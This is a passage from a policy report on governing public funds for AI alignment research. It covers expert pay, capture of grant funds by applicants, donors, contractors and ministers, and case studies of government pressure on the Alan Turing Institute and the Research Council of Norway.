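| Contractor (German agencies) | Agency staff and outside reviewers | Unknown | The ministry can lose their knowledge if the contract moves |

AI companies commonly offer experienced researchers several hundred thousand dollars a year before shares and bonuses. Public and charitable employers in Britain pay much less. In October 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, advertised for a *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* to lead work on language models, at a salary of £96,000 to £115,000 (at most about $153,000). ARIA can pay more, but the best candidates would still usually take a large pay cut.

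A grant programme needs few such people, however. Screening and monitoring for a fund like the Alignment Project might take three full-time researchers, on the rough estimate used earlier. Paying each of them £300,000 instead of £115,000 would add £555,000 a year, about 2% of the £27 million the fund awarded. A ministry could afford this, but it would have to justify paying three grant managers far more than the senior officials above them. An arm's-length agency with its own pay rules would find this much easier. Higher pay would not solve everything, since even Coefficient Giving, which is free of civil service rules, is short of grantmakers.

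Panels avoid the salary problem because their members keep their university jobs and give the funder a few days a year. That is enough for choosing between finished proposals, but less suitable for supervising a project every month or noticing, as ARIA's programme director did, that a call has become outdated.

The departure of AISI's alignment team was the most damaging loss of expertise in any of the cases, but it was not AISI's only senior departure in 2026. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, gave up her full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She had helped build the institute's technical research and was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. AISI kept some access to her knowledge because she stayed on as vice-chair. A ministry could likewise keep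 departing grant staff as part-time reviewers, as long as they had not joined an organisation seeking its grants.

### Capture by applicants

Applicants have the most influence when they also judge applications, so the charity model, as Canada runs it, is the most exposed to capture. CIFAR's AI chairs sat on its advisory council and won most of the early awards. CIFAR uses outside reviewers and published scoring weights as safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell how well these work because they do not know how many chairs applied.

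Ministry units can be captured too, since AISI's own research sponsors made most of the Alignment Project's rejections. Li's findings partly justify this arrangement, because the sponsors probably also knew more about the proposals than the panel did.

A fund of this size could not use its own results to detect a bias like the one Li measured. If a 3.1% advantage applied to all 60 of the Alignment Project's winners, it would account for fewer than two of the grants, and chance could easily produce a difference that large. Li needed tens of thousands of applications, and she had to work with the panels' final scores because the NIH destroyed individual reviewers' scores after each meeting. Alignment funders could keep individual scores, record which reviewers had cited or worked with each applicant, and combine their data over several years. Until they do, they will have to rely on judgement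 when setting rules on who may vote.

### Capture by AI companies and donors

The pooled fund is the most exposed to influence from companies and donors, particularly where donors may score proposals themselves, as in the Alignment Project. The strongest safeguard in the cases was the US National Science Foundation's rule that its partners could not take part in decisions. The rule seems to have worked, since many of the projects were some distance from the main donor's concerns. But that donor was a foundation, so the rule has not been tested with a donor whose products the researchers might criticise.

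Recusal has a weaker record at the top of an organisation. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, resigned over his job at Anthropic despite a recusal plan. Li's findings don't help a funder in this position, because the reviewers she studied shared a research subject with applicants, whereas a company employee has a salary and perhaps shares at stake. She told Kellogg Insight that in financial regulation the harm from bias might well outweigh the benefit of expertise, but that nobody yet knew whether it did.

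Conflicts of interest are harder to manage when they come from job prospects than from existing jobs. An AI specialist whom a ministry hires for 24 months has to look for another post well before the term ends, and the most likely employers are AI companies, grant applicants and donors. Even without a bribe, a reviewer may avoid annoying people who might soon interview them. The short terms that help a ministry recruit experts can therefore also make those experts easier to influence.

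A cooling-off period, in which a former official may not join an organisation they dealt with, reduces this risk. British civil servants already need permission for some jobs after leaving. A long ban would put off candidates who have already accepted lower pay, but the funder could pay them during the wait, which would cost £57,500 per person for six months at £115,000 a year. The ban would have to be broad to cover cases like AISI's, because former AISI researchers joined a new foundation-funded non-profit rather than a company that had received AISI grants.

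### Capture by the intermediary's own staff

Contracted managers have the clearest motive to serve themselves, because their income depends on the programme continuing. In an extreme case, insiders at Agenor, a European Commission contractor, held contracts under the programme they were helping to run. More typically, a German project management agency has little reason to tell the ministry that a programme should end.

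The usual safeguard is to put the contract out to tender again. This has worked poorly in Germany because the existing agencies nearly always kept their contracts, and a manager who expects to win again has little to fear from a new tender.

At ARIA and AISI, the staff's interests were intellectual rather than financial. AISI's researchers favoured theory they thought others underrated, and ARIA moved Safeguarded AI towards verified software, the speciality of its next chief executive. Li's result is more reassuring here, since people often prefer a subject because they know a lot about it. But her panels had many members with different specialities, while a programme director or a small team can follow one preference for years. ARIA's fixed terms limit this only if a director's successor brings a fresh opinion, and Safeguarded AI's new director had worked on it from the beginning.

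### Ministers and the Alan Turing Institute

Ministers can capture a fund by making it serve a passing political priority instead of the purpose parliament funded. This is harder to identify than other kinds of capture, because ministers are accountable to parliament and are supposed to set priorities. The direct model is in principle the most exposed, because a ministry unit has no board to resist an instruction, but two of the clearest interventions of recent years involved bodies with boards.

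The Alan Turing Institute is a charity that the government and five universities set up in 2015. It added AI to its remit in 2017. It carries out research and spends about a quarter of its budget on grants to partner institutions. Its trustees, none of whom the minister appoints, set its strategy and hire its chief executive.

The institute's funding gave the government much more power over it than its constitution did. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* shows that £22.7 million of its £49 million income that year came from public research councils. Most of that came from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which had awarded a core grant of £100 million over five years, with a review midway. Another £14.4 million came through a trading subsidiary that works with the defence and security services, and £0.2 million came from donations. The institute's free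 reserves would have covered about seven months of operating costs.

The Alan Turing Institute also had problems before any minister intervened. An independent review had found that its governance was holding it back, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reported that the same review had stressed the need for sustained core funding. In 2024–25 the institute's leaders reviewed more than 100 research projects and closed, completed or spun out 78 of them so that it could concentrate on defence, health and the environment. They said this followed the research council's conditions as well as the trustees' strategy. At the end of 2024, 93 staff signed a letter saying they lacked confidence in the leadership.

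In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the chair of the Alan Turing Institute. The Guardian's *Head of UK’s beleaguered Alan Turing Institute resigns* (2025) reported that he wanted the institute to focus on defence and national security, and asked for "careful consideration" of whether it had the right executives for this. The BBC's *Head of UK's Turing AI Institute resigns after funding threat* reported that he said further government investment would depend on the institute delivering his vision. Staff then complained to the Charity Commission, the regulator, that losing the money could lead to the institute's collapse.

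The institute gave way within weeks. On 15 August its leaders promised to "step up" defence and security work, and to keep health and environmental research where it supported the aims of the government and other funders (Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025)). On 4 September the chief executive, Jean Innes, announced that she was stepping down, saying that the institute's transformation was nearly complete and the time was right for new leadership. The Charity Commission opened a regulatory compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025).

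Kyle lost his post in a reshuffle that month, but the policy continued. In 2026 a UKRI review recognised the institute's scientific excellence and called for clearer focus, stronger governance and better value for money (UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*). It recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*. The trustees' new chief executive, George Williamson, had run a government unit that makes equipment for the intelligence agencies. By the end of November reviewers saw "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

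The government has a reasonable case. It was the main funder, outside reviewers had found weaknesses, and the institute already did a lot of defence work. The trustees kept their legal powers and could have refused. Staff had wanted new leaders before Kyle wrote, and some still wanted a complete change after Innes resigned (Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025)). It would be wrong to blame Kyle for the 78 projects, because the institute's leaders had made those decisions earlier.

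But a board that faces insolvency if it refuses is not free to decide. The minister also went beyond asking for better management by naming the subject he wanted and suggesting that the executives might have to change. Harin Sellahewa, a computing professor at the University of Buckingham, told the BBC that the institute might lose its role as the national centre for AI if its focus became so narrow. The UKRI review supports the government less than it might seem to, because UKRI distributes the government's money and the recommended mission was close to what ministers had been urging, as UKTN (2026) noted.

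Charitable status did little to protect the choice of research subjects. A ministry that had given the institute an alignment programme in 2024 would now depend on whether the institute's leaders counted alignment as national resilience. They might. But Stan (2026), in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*, reports Williamson saying that he has seen no convincing evidence for the probabilities of human extinction that some in the industry quote. Someone with that opinion can still value alignment research, but may give it a lower priority.

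### Ministers and the Research Council of Norway

Norway's research minister could act more directly than Kyle, because the government appoints the board of the Research Council of Norway, the country's main public research funder. In May 2022 the minister, Ola Borten Moe, dismissed the whole board and appointed a new one under Kristin Halvorsen, a former finance minister. He gave the council's finances as his reason. It had promised researchers more money than its expected income would cover, and forecasts showed a large shortfall in the following years.

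The minister argued that a public agency may not plan to spend money that parliament has not approved, and that the board was responsible for its budget. If he had not acted, he would have had to explain the shortfall to parliament himself.

The board's defenders blamed the way the state funded the council, which received its money a year at a time but signed grants lasting several years. Projects often started slowly, so unspent money built up, and governments wanted the council to use these reserves. It could only do this by making more awards, whose costs then arrived in later years. In their view, the ministry shared responsibility for the problem and could have agreed a recovery plan with the existing board. Critics also feared that future boards would be more cautious about disagreeing with a minister.

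Borten Moe did not take over the selection of projects, and the stated dispute was about money rather than subjects, so in that sense the council kept its arm's-length status. But a financial correction also affects research, because an agency has to honour the grants it has already signed. Suppose an agency spends £100 million a year on four-year grants, and £75 million of next year's budget is already committed. If it has to save £20 million, it must take nearly all of it from the £25 million for new grants, cutting them by about 80%. Most of the cut falls on researchers who don't already hold grants, so a new field such as alignment would lose more than most.

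Arm's-length status therefore protected individual funding decisions in Norway and left the trustees formally in charge in Britain, but it did not protect the leadership in either country. Signed grants protected researchers more firmly than the independence of the body that awarded them. ARIA's freedom to choose its own research subjects is more secure than the Turing Institute's because it is set in statute, so a minister would need Parliament to change the law to remove it. A minister could still reduce ARIA's budget, and no government has yet tested how far the agency would resist.
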